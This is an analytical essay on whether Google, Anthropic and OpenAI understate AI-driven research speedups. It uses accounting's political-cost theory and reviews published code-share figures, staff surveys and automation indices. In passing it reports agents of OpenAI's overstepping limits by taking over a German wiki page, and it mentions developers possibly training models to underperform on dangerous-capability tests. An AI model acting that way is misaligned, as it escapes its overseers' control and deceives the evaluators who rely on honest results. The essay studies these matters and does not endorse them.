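# AI Developers' Public Claims About Internal AI Use as Evidence on Whether They Understate Research Speedups

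## The hypothesis that AI companies understate research speedups

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the world's most capable AI systems, use them in their own research, and publish statements about how much of the work the systems do. The *understatement hypothesis* is the claim that AI companies report less AI-driven research acceleration than they believe they have, in order to avoid regulation or other duties. The idea comes from accounting theory, which holds that large firms under political scrutiny often prefer to report lower profits. The companies' safety duties depend on what AI can do for research, which the share of code written by AI does not measure. So although such openness seems to contradict the hypothesis, a company that fears regulation could announce that AI writes much of its code and still understate its research speedup.

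### AI research and its automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research and development (AI R&D) as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. The report grew out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It divides the work roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide where to use computing power, and research engineers, who write the code, fix bugs, build datasets and keep experiments from crashing.

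*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) counts as automation any use of AI to carry out part of the research process, from choosing an idea to designing and running experiments and analyzing the results. The term therefore covers both a researcher who asks a chatbot for hypotheses and a team of artificial researchers that does everything. So far, engineering is the most automated part. One machine learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have built alone. Some observers see this as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see AI as a better tool, like the spreadsheet.

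Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what such a loop would need. Better algorithms let a company reach a given level of capability with less computing power, and more capable AI then helps to find the next algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity: the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input. Algorithmic progress accelerates by itself, with no added staff or computing power, when

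a + (b × c) > 1

Here *a* is the elasticity of new algorithmic improvements with respect to the efficiency already achieved, *b* is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to AI capabilities, and *c* is the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so the outcome depends on the product of *b* and *c*. A shortage of computing power for experiments can lower *b* however capable the AI is.

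Cunningham and colleagues also tentatively quantify the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores into one measure of capability. Each one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. They derived the 9% from reported gains in engineers' productivity. Whether companies understate those gains therefore matters, because if they do, the true figure is closer to 15%.

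A regulator might worry well before that point. Toner and colleagues warn that as automation grows, people understand and control less of the research and have less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. The gap between a company's internal and public systems may also widen. Outsiders can probe a released model, but, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out, they have no comparable view of a model that a company uses only internally. Waiting for full automation would also be risky, because research could accelerate substantially before then. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility.

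Estimates of the harm from a large speedup are still guesswork. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had to define a threefold acceleration of progress and then choose signs of upheaval whose odds forecasters could estimate. The signs chosen were unprecedented swings in world energy consumption and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. By the summer of 2026, worry about such a speedup had spread beyond specialists. Fortune (2026) quoted the AI researcher David Krueger, who called it "insane" to hand self-improvement over to a system whose goals are not clearly aligned with what people intend.

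### The political cost hypothesis

Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, tried to explain why some managers lobby for accounting rules that lower their firms' reported earnings. Their model combined taxes, regulation, managers' pay plans, bookkeeping costs and what they called political costs. It predicted that large firms would support a new standard that cut their reported earnings, and that all other firms would oppose the standard if the extra bookkeeping made lobbying worth the expense. They tested the prediction on companies' letters to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, about a proposal to adjust accounts for general inflation, and found that the letters fitted the theory.

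Political costs are what a company loses when its reported figures draw regulation, investigation or public demands. High profits give legislators and campaigners an argument for new taxes or price controls, and the biggest firms attract most of the attention. *Positive Accounting Theory*, a 1986 textbook, makes the general claim that, other things equal, the larger the firm, the more likely its managers are to choose accounting methods that lower current reported profit by pushing earnings into later periods. Managers can do this without fraud because accounting rules leave choices open, such as how quickly to write off the cost of a factory.

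For an AI company, the sensitive figure would be research acceleration. A company that reported a large speedup would give legislators a reason to act, and it might owe expensive safeguards under its own safety framework. It could understate the speedup without lying by defining it narrowly, putting a cautious question in a staff survey, or publishing the low end of a range. It also has more freedom than an accountant. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, observes that an expert board writes American accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision, while AI companies write their own safety thresholds and then judge whether they have met them. The analogy is weaker in another respect. Watts and Zimmerman's managers could not stay silent, because a listed company must publish its profit, but the early transparency rules that Toner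 and colleagues reviewed, California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, do little to make a company publish anything about how far it has automated its research.

As a claim about AI companies, the hypothesis is mainly an inference from accounting theory, though writers on AI have suggested parts of it. The closest match is a 2025 forum essay, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which lists reasons for a company to hide an extreme research speedup, including fear that a government would shut it down, slow it down or nationalise it. But the essay is about a company concealing a whole programme in the future, an outcome it describes as somewhat unlikely. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions in passing that developers may want their systems to look less capable on tests of dangerous abilities and could train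 them to underperform.

The best evidence for the motive comes from Anthropic. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to levels of capability, implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic came to see this as a perverse incentive, because the company had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so could bring very burdensome measures. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky's account is insider testimony that the incentive existed and that people felt it, but he also said he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

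### What a company stands to lose and to gain

The fines are small. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, compared with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Crossing an internal threshold also has lighter consequences than it used to, at least at Anthropic. Williams and Freund report that the company dropped its commitment to pause, and that reaching the threshold for automated research now commits it to pursuing goals in a published safety roadmap, which it says are not hard commitments. A company that understates its speedups today would mostly be guarding against rules that do not exist yet, or against public alarm forcing it to slow down.

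Such a slowdown would be extremely expensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the AI narrative and that a record third of American wealth was tied to the same shares. A frightening speedup figure could therefore cost a great deal, but the same exposure gives politicians a strong reason to hesitate before acting on one.

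Other audiences reward companies for reporting large speedups. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that AI companies were not already working in secret because founders like to build in public, recruits want to join something important and well known, and investors look for growth in users and revenue. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. Customers matter too, because all three companies sell coding tools, and news that a tool's makers depend on it is strong advertising. Boasting may also carry little political risk. The forum essay predicts that the public would brush aside even a sincere warning that AI was massively speeding up research, because people have already heard so much hype.

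Theory alone therefore does not show whether a company will overstate or understate its figures. That probably depends on who reads a given figure and what consequences it has.

### Blanket and selective understatement

*Blanket understatement* is the hypothesis that companies play down every sign that AI speeds up their work. If it were true, companies would publish low figures, or none, for the share of their code written by AI, and executives would describe AI as a modest aid to human researchers. OpenAI would not have announced a plan to build an automated researcher. Blanket understatement is easy to test because a few prominent boasts are strong evidence against it.

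Under the *selective understatement* version of the hypothesis, companies understate only the figures that trigger duties and speak freely about the rest. They should talk a lot about AI-written code and share impressive anecdotes from engineers. But when a safety framework names a figure, they should be reticent about it, give low estimates or change its definition in a convenient way. The same company should also sound bolder in its marketing than in its risk reports about the same models. The understatement should grow as a figure nears its threshold and shrink once crossing the threshold has lighter consequences, which makes Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 a useful dividing line.

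The selective form of the hypothesis is compatible with almost any amount of openness, which is its weakness, so anyone who holds it has to say what would count against it. Such evidence would include a company announcing, against its interest, that it had crossed a threshold that brings burdensome duties, outside reviewers with access to internal data arriving at the speedup the company had published, or a company being just as cautious about figures that don't affect its duties.

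Both forms concern what a company believes, so a company that sincerely underestimates its own speedup is mistaken but is not understating it in this sense. The distinction matters because speedups are hard to measure. METR's reviewers, commenting on Anthropic's risk report, point to research showing how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

### Five terms and an example

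A hypothetical example makes the basic concepts easier to distinguish. Suppose a company's pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.4, multiplied by computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.6. Last year it used no AI in its research. This year AI writes 80% of its new code and doubles each researcher's output. The company also doubles its computing power but keeps the same number of staff. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards once AI doubles the pace of progress.

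| Term | Meaning | At the imaginary company |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Percentage of a company's new or merged code that it attributes to AI | 80% |
| Labour uplift | Factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher or engineer gets done per unit of time | 2 |
| Progress speedup | Factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than they would without AI's help | About 1.3 |
| Observed acceleration | Factor by which capabilities improve faster than in an earlier period, whatever the cause | 2 |
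| Threshold | Level of capability or acceleration at which a safety framework, or a law, requires more of the company | A progress speedup of 2, not reached |

The pace doubles, because 2^0.4 × 2^0.6 = 2. Extra computing power alone would have raised it by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, so AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.3 (2 ÷ 1.5). The company could truthfully announce that AI writes four-fifths of its code, that its researchers get twice as much done and that its models are improving twice as fast as last year, and still be well short of its threshold.

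Although the exponents are invented, the quantities do differ. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, separates the amount of code that researchers merge from their total effective output, since coding is only part of the job. Anthropic cautions in *When AI builds itself* that a count of lines "measures quantity over quality". Cunningham and colleagues treat higher research productivity as one link in a chain that later bottlenecks can weaken.

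The example also shows that a company could most easily understate its progress speedup through its estimate of how fast it would have moved without AI. The speedup depends on that pace, which nobody can observe, although outsiders can estimate observed acceleration from benchmark scores. A company that wanted to stay under its threshold could attribute more of the acceleration to computing power, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

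### When a statement counts as evidence

A public statement tells the understatement hypothesis apart from a rival only if the two make the statement unequally likely. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | understatement) ÷ P(statement | rival)

A ratio above 1 favours understatement, and a ratio below 1 favours the rival. If the ratio is exactly 1, the statement favours neither, however striking it sounds. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their prior odds on the hypothesis by the ratio.

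A company that understates its research speedups across the board is very unlikely to announce that AI writes most of its code, while a company that reports candidly might well do so. The ratio is therefore far below 1, and the announcement is strong evidence against blanket understatement. A company that understates selectively is about as likely to make the announcement as a candid one, so the ratio for selective understatement is close to 1, even if the company repeats the announcement every quarter.

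The likelihood ratio for a company's statement depends as much on the rival hypothesis as on the statement itself. Publishing no speedup figure looks suspicious if the alternative is a company that would disclose everything it knew. But Toner and colleagues give ordinary reasons for patchy disclosure: companies often lack incentives to spend much on collecting the data, and details of how they use AI in research may be valuable to competitors. If the alternative is a company that is guarding trade secrets or has never measured its speedup, the likelihood ratio for silence is much closer to 1.

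## What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI say about their internal use of AI

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on different aspects of their internal use of AI. Google reports the share of its code generated by AI, usually to investors. Anthropic's first claims were imprecise remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it has since published measurements of code, output per person and research work. OpenAI set deadlines for automating its research and later released data on how its researchers use agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. The share of code generated by AI is the only quantity that all three have publicly discussed.

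| Date | Speaker and audience | Share | What the speaker counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai of Google, to investors | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| April 2025 | Pichai, to investors | Well over 30% | Checked-in code with AI suggestions that engineers had accepted |
| September 2025 | Amodei of Anthropic, in public remarks | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
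| October 2025 | Amodei, in a public interview | 90% "on many teams" | Code written at Anthropic |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code that AI generated |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, to the public | 70–90% | Code across the whole company |
| April 2026 | Google, to the public | 75% | New code "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |
| April 2026 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, in public remarks | Similar to Anthropic's | Code that OpenAI's models wrote or co-wrote |
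| May 2026 | Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and attributable to Claude |

### Google's code share

Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors on a quarterly earnings call in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Eighteen months later, the share had roughly tripled.

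Google's description of the figure has changed. On the April 2025 call, Pichai described it as code that engineers had checked in (saved to the company's shared codebase) after accepting AI suggestions. An accepted suggestion can be as small as the end of a line the engineer had begun typing. By 2026, an AI-generated change could be a whole feature that an agent built from a short instruction. Both count as AI-generated code, so the rising percentage misses much of the change in what engineers delegate. Google's wording for the 75% figure also doesn't specify how much engineers rewrote before approving the code.

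In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Pichai estimated that AI had raised Google's engineering velocity, the speed at which its engineers as a whole get work done, by about 10%. That is a labour uplift of 1.1. He had put the code share at well over 30% that same spring, but he treated velocity as the more important metric and acknowledged that it was hard to measure. A company that understates its productivity gains might give such a low estimate, but so might one that had measured carefully and found that the coding tools of the time helped only a little.

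### Anthropic's 90% forecast and Greenblatt's check

Amodei's best-known figure comes from his March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He did not limit the forecast to Anthropic, though people who later argued about it have mostly treated it as if he did.

Six months later, Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported the 90% figure without that qualification.

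Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He had no access to Anthropic's records and relied on public statements and private conversations with employees. His reading of the forecast was generous to Amodei in some ways. It covered only Anthropic and counted AI-written code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. It left out synthetic training data and probably one-off code that never entered a shared codebase.

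On that reading, Greenblatt concluded that the forecast had failed. AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but across the company the share was "more like 50%". He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if he counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away. He expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026.

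Outsiders cannot fully check Greenblatt's 50% figure because part of his evidence is private. But the transcript alone shows Amodei retreating from a company-wide claim when Benioff pressed him. Greenblatt pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that his prediction had succeeded and that AI was progressing quickly. If developers always understated AI's contribution, their executives would not round it up in public. Greenblatt put little trust in Amodei's offhand figures but believed precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. He urged the company to publish the share of its code written by AI somewhere similar and to define the measure.

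By January 2026, individual engineers at Anthropic were saying that AI wrote 100% of their code, while Anthropic gave a company-wide range of 70–90%. The engineers' reports are good evidence that it is possible to stop writing code by hand, but poor evidence about the average, because the people who have changed their habits most are the most likely to talk about it.

### The figures in *When AI builds itself*

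Anthropic published a defined figure on 4 June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The post was aimed at the public and policymakers, and also discussed a possible pause in AI development. Investors were surely reading it too, since the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders had quoted figures of 90% or more, but the company explained in a footnote that those estimates included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The company also calls its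 count conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because some of the lines it does not credit to Claude were generated by other automatic tools rather than written by hand.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The post's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, a slightly different comparison because output was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It adds that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad their code.

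The two figures look slightly odd together. If a typical engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the engineer still writes 1.6 times as much by hand as they merged in total in 2024 (0.2 × 8). That seems unlikely, since some engineers report having written no code for months. More likely, Claude's true share is well above 80%, as the footnote suggests. At 90%, the handwritten code would be 0.8 times the 2024 total.

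To measure productivity, Anthropic relied on its employees' own estimates. In March 2026 it polled 130 people from across its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This is an estimate of labour uplift, and it excludes tasks that people take on only because AI has made them easier. Anthropic thought the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question and partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still found the overall picture plausible.

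The post also reports how often coding sessions succeeded without the user having to correct anything, as judged by a separate copy of Claude. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many staff thought that Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now about equal to it. Claude wrote so much code that reviewing it had become a bottleneck.

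Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on 129 real sessions, selected because the researcher had gone down an unproductive path. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session had turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic reports in a footnote that, at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

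In the post, Anthropic says it asked Mythos Preview to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster, and the model achieved an average speedup of about 52 times. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. The result is a score on a fixed test and depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup.

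### The R&D Automation Index

Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced an R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure research work directly. The main result was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, to grade work by how much of it AI does. A Korean-language summary for the PyTorch developer community, Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, sets out the upper levels and Anthropic's results for August 2026:

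| Level | AI's role | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Fully autonomous | 0% |
| AL4 | Leads | 26% |
| AL3 or above | Collaborates, leads or works autonomously | Over 90% |

By subtraction, Claude collaborated on at least 64% of the work without leading it. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (KSL) put the share that Claude led at 1% in March. The rise is steep, but the graded scale may exaggerate it. If much of the work was just below the threshold between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement in the model could have moved a large share of it above the threshold.

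For now, the 26% is Anthropic's assessment of its own work, and the rating depends on an AI judge. Park says that to verify the result, an outsider would need a method common to all companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly. It also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

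Even if the rating is accurate, it measures the share of research that Claude leads, not how fast the research goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding it up much if people still had to wait for experiments to finish, or if that quarter had not been delaying the rest. Anthropic also cautions that it would expect the numbers to shift if AI companies agreed to coordinate their pace.

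According to the same release, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system screened each action before an agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000. In a sample week in July, safety work used 6% of the computing power that went to AI research, and 12% of the computing power that went to research led by AI.

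In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) added data on staff. By August, interactive agents, which an employee directs in a session, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. These averages could have risen because Anthropic was hiring different people, and it was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. But Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, which a change in hiring cannot explain. Employees may still have adopted the tools just as their workload was growing.

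They also found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. In earlier research on its own engineers, Anthropic cautioned that these engineers are a privileged group with early access to the best tools.

### OpenAI's goals and its September 2026 post

OpenAI has said less about how much of its code AI writes. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the percentage of OpenAI's code that its models were authoring or co-authoring was similar to Anthropic's. "Co-authoring" could include a file that a person mostly wrote.

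OpenAI's goals for automating AI research are better known than its claims about current internal use. In October 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A company's measurements can be checked against its records, while its goals show only what it wants and is willing to be known for wanting. OpenAI could have set the same two dates whether its agents were adding 5% to the pace of research in October 2025 or doubling it, so the announcement is almost no evidence of the speedup at the time. It does count against the idea that developers play down everything about their internal use of AI, since OpenAI chose to make these goals public. Amodei's 90% figure started as a forecast, which can fail without anyone having misdescribed the present. Once Amodei said that it had come true, he was making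 a claim about Anthropic's existing code, which Greenblatt could test.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of having a research intern. It meant a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days.

Gear Live (2026), a technology site, remarked that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The definition is easy to satisfy. It contains no success rate, so a system that only occasionally completed tasks of several days might qualify. It requires human direction, so frequent corrections do not count against the system. The term "well-defined" leaves people to decide what is worth investigating, which is a large part of a researcher's job. OpenAI also had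 a reason to declare success, since missing its public deadline would have been embarrassing. The declaration is therefore weaker evidence of what the system can do than the data OpenAI released with it.

At the start of 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation made only modest use of agents. By mid-August the median person was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and someone at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 240 working days, $600 a day would come to $144,000. OpenAI calculated the daily amounts at the prices it charges outside customers, so they measure volume of use, not the company's spending.

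OpenAI also compared the total running time of agents in its research organisation with the total working time of people there. Before June 2026 the agents' total was lower. By mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. A researcher who runs four agents for eight hours adds four agent-workdays, whether or not the output is useful.

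OpenAI also reports measures that are closer to research output. Researchers were contributing code faster, and in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

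To see what researchers were delegating, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring later grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces, which makes planning look small because deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer words than coding one. The company separately says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

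Some of OpenAI's more persuasive evidence comes from routine records of researchers asking colleagues for help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Nobody kept these records to impress the public, although OpenAI did choose which of them to publish.

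OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped tasks by how long a human would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But over the most recent six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The company excluded sessions whose outcome was unclear, which would inflate the success rates if those sessions tended to be failures.

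OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. They cover most use of coding agents, and they count people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. OpenAI also warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these metrics, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. It published the measurements days after evidence emerged of a swarm of its agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident it had failed to disclose (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI could easily have postponed a post about how much it relied on its agents if it had wanted at all costs to avoid alarm about them.

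### How the choice of count changes the number

Much of the disagreement about the share of code that AI writes comes from counting different code. Suppose a company merges 10,000 lines of code in a week, of which AI wrote 5,000. Its staff also run 40,000 lines of throwaway scripts, of which AI wrote 39,000. The company can truthfully report 50% for merged code or 88% for all code (44,000 out of 50,000). Greenblatt's two estimates for Anthropic differ for this reason, and so do Anthropic's "over 80%" and its leaders' "90% or more".

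AI's share of the code also depends on whether a company counts lines or changes. If AI writes one change of 900 lines and engineers write four changes of 25 lines each, AI has written 90% of the lines but only 20% of the changes. The short changes may have been harder to get right. Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines, while Pichai's description in April 2025 could also fit a count of changes that contain some AI help.

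Individual teams can also differ widely from the company-wide average. If ten teams produce equal amounts of code, and AI writes 90% of it on three teams and 33% on the other seven, the company-wide share is about 50%. An executive could correctly say that AI writes 90% of the code on several teams, but a listener who missed "on several teams" would overestimate the company-wide share by about 40 points. Redwood Research found that something close to this happened after Amodei's conversation with Benioff.

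Even carefully defined figures tend to change when other people repeat them. The Decoder, a technology news site, said in its headline about *When AI builds itself* that Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, but the company had measured over 80%. *RSI Is the New AGI* gave the first quarter of 2023 as the baseline for the eightfold rise in code per engineer, while Anthropic's post gives 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another.

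Anthropic has made bolder claims about its code share in speech than in writing. The selective form of the understatement hypothesis predicts a similar gap for research speedups, with companies claiming larger ones in marketing than in risk reports. But the gap in Anthropic's code-share claims exists even though a high code share brings it no extra safety duties. People are generally more careful in formal documents than when speaking in public, so a cautious tone in a risk report is weaker evidence of understatement than it might first seem.

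Counts of agents' time are also hard to compare. Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to each human hour covers the whole company but only interactive agents, while OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 covers the total running time of agents in its research organisation. Agents may also do little work in the hours counted. Anthropic's employment study found that an agent sits idle for 80% of an interactive session while it waits for a person to answer, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit*, a newsletter article about the study (Dominguez, 2026). If the six hours include that waiting, agents were active for about 1.2 hours for every hour that an employee worked.

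## Three readings of these statements

People who accept every figure in these announcements can still disagree about whether Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are honest about how much AI speeds up their research. On the *candour reading*, companies that talk this freely about AI building AI are not hiding their speedups. On the *selective reading*, they talk freely about code because the subject is harmless, so only figures near a threshold can show whether they understate. On the *promotional reading*, they mainly overstate their speedups, because the claims help sell products and support valuations.

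Some people openly defend the promotional reading. Writers on AI have argued for parts of the other two, but nobody appears to have presented either in print as an answer to the understatement hypothesis, so the versions here are partly reconstructions.

### The candour reading

A company afraid of regulation would not advertise that AI builds its AI, or name a date for an automated researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has come closest to arguing this. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's recent pace of progress at about twice the earlier rate, which shocked many readers. Mowshowitz replied in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that people with inside information "were already shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim and timelines were short.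 Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asked whether anyone had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace.

Mowshowitz was criticising readers who had ignored the warnings, but his remark also bears on whether companies understate their acceleration. If they had been hiding most of it, an outside review should have surprised people who took them at their word. Mowshowitz was one of those people, and he changed his views only slightly.

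AI companies and their staff have spoken publicly and often about automating AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Clark, who also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 AI researchers, observed that the top companies often claim in public to be on track for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

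The rest of the case is inference. Political backlash would come from legislators and voters, few of whom will ever read a safety framework. News that AI is building its own successor is much more likely to frighten them than a speedup factor of 1.8 in a risk report. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that results showing AI outperforming human researchers could stir public fears of unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. A company trying to avoid such fears would remove its alarming statements before it adjusted its speedup figures, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published such statements.

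Developers have also made claims about more than code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported an observed acceleration in the length of task AI models can reliably complete, which was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. IFP reports that by August, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested capabilities had been growing faster since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup. A company that wanted to hide an acceleration could have left Epoch AI's result unchallenged.

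However, the warnings are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Clark wrote that he based his estimate on public information, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic knew privately. A developer could also warn about 2028 while understating its speedup in 2026. And the employees who sign open letters may not be the ones who write their employers' risk reports.

Some well-informed people were also surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had followed Anthropic's claims closely enough to check Amodei's 90% claim, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Perhaps he had discounted the companies' statements too heavily, as Mowshowitz thinks people did. But emphatic statements without a speedup figure would have left him in much the same position. Mowshowitz partly answers this by pointing to a system card, published six weeks before METR's assessment, that put the speedup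 at 1.5 or more. Inattention is therefore a fair explanation for surprise in November, but not for a forecast made earlier in the year.

### The selective reading

Nothing happens to a company when the share of its code written by AI reaches a particular level. IFP points out that neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires disclosures specific to automated research. Companies therefore decide for themselves what to reveal, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the result as "incomplete and uneven".

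Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research depends instead on how fast capabilities improve. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automation is responsible rather than extra computing power. Even if every engineer at Anthropic stopped writing code by hand, the company might meet neither condition.

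A high code share also advertises the companies' coding tools, so an honest company and an understating one have equal reason to publish it.

A good record on speedup figures may be just as uninformative. Suppose a company's framework requires new safeguards at a progress speedup of 2. While the company believes its speedup is 1.2, it has no reason to understate the number, and it might report it accurately for two years. It would have a reason once it believed the speedup was 2.1 and could avoid the safeguards by reporting 1.9. An outsider could infer very little from the earlier reports about what the company would do then.

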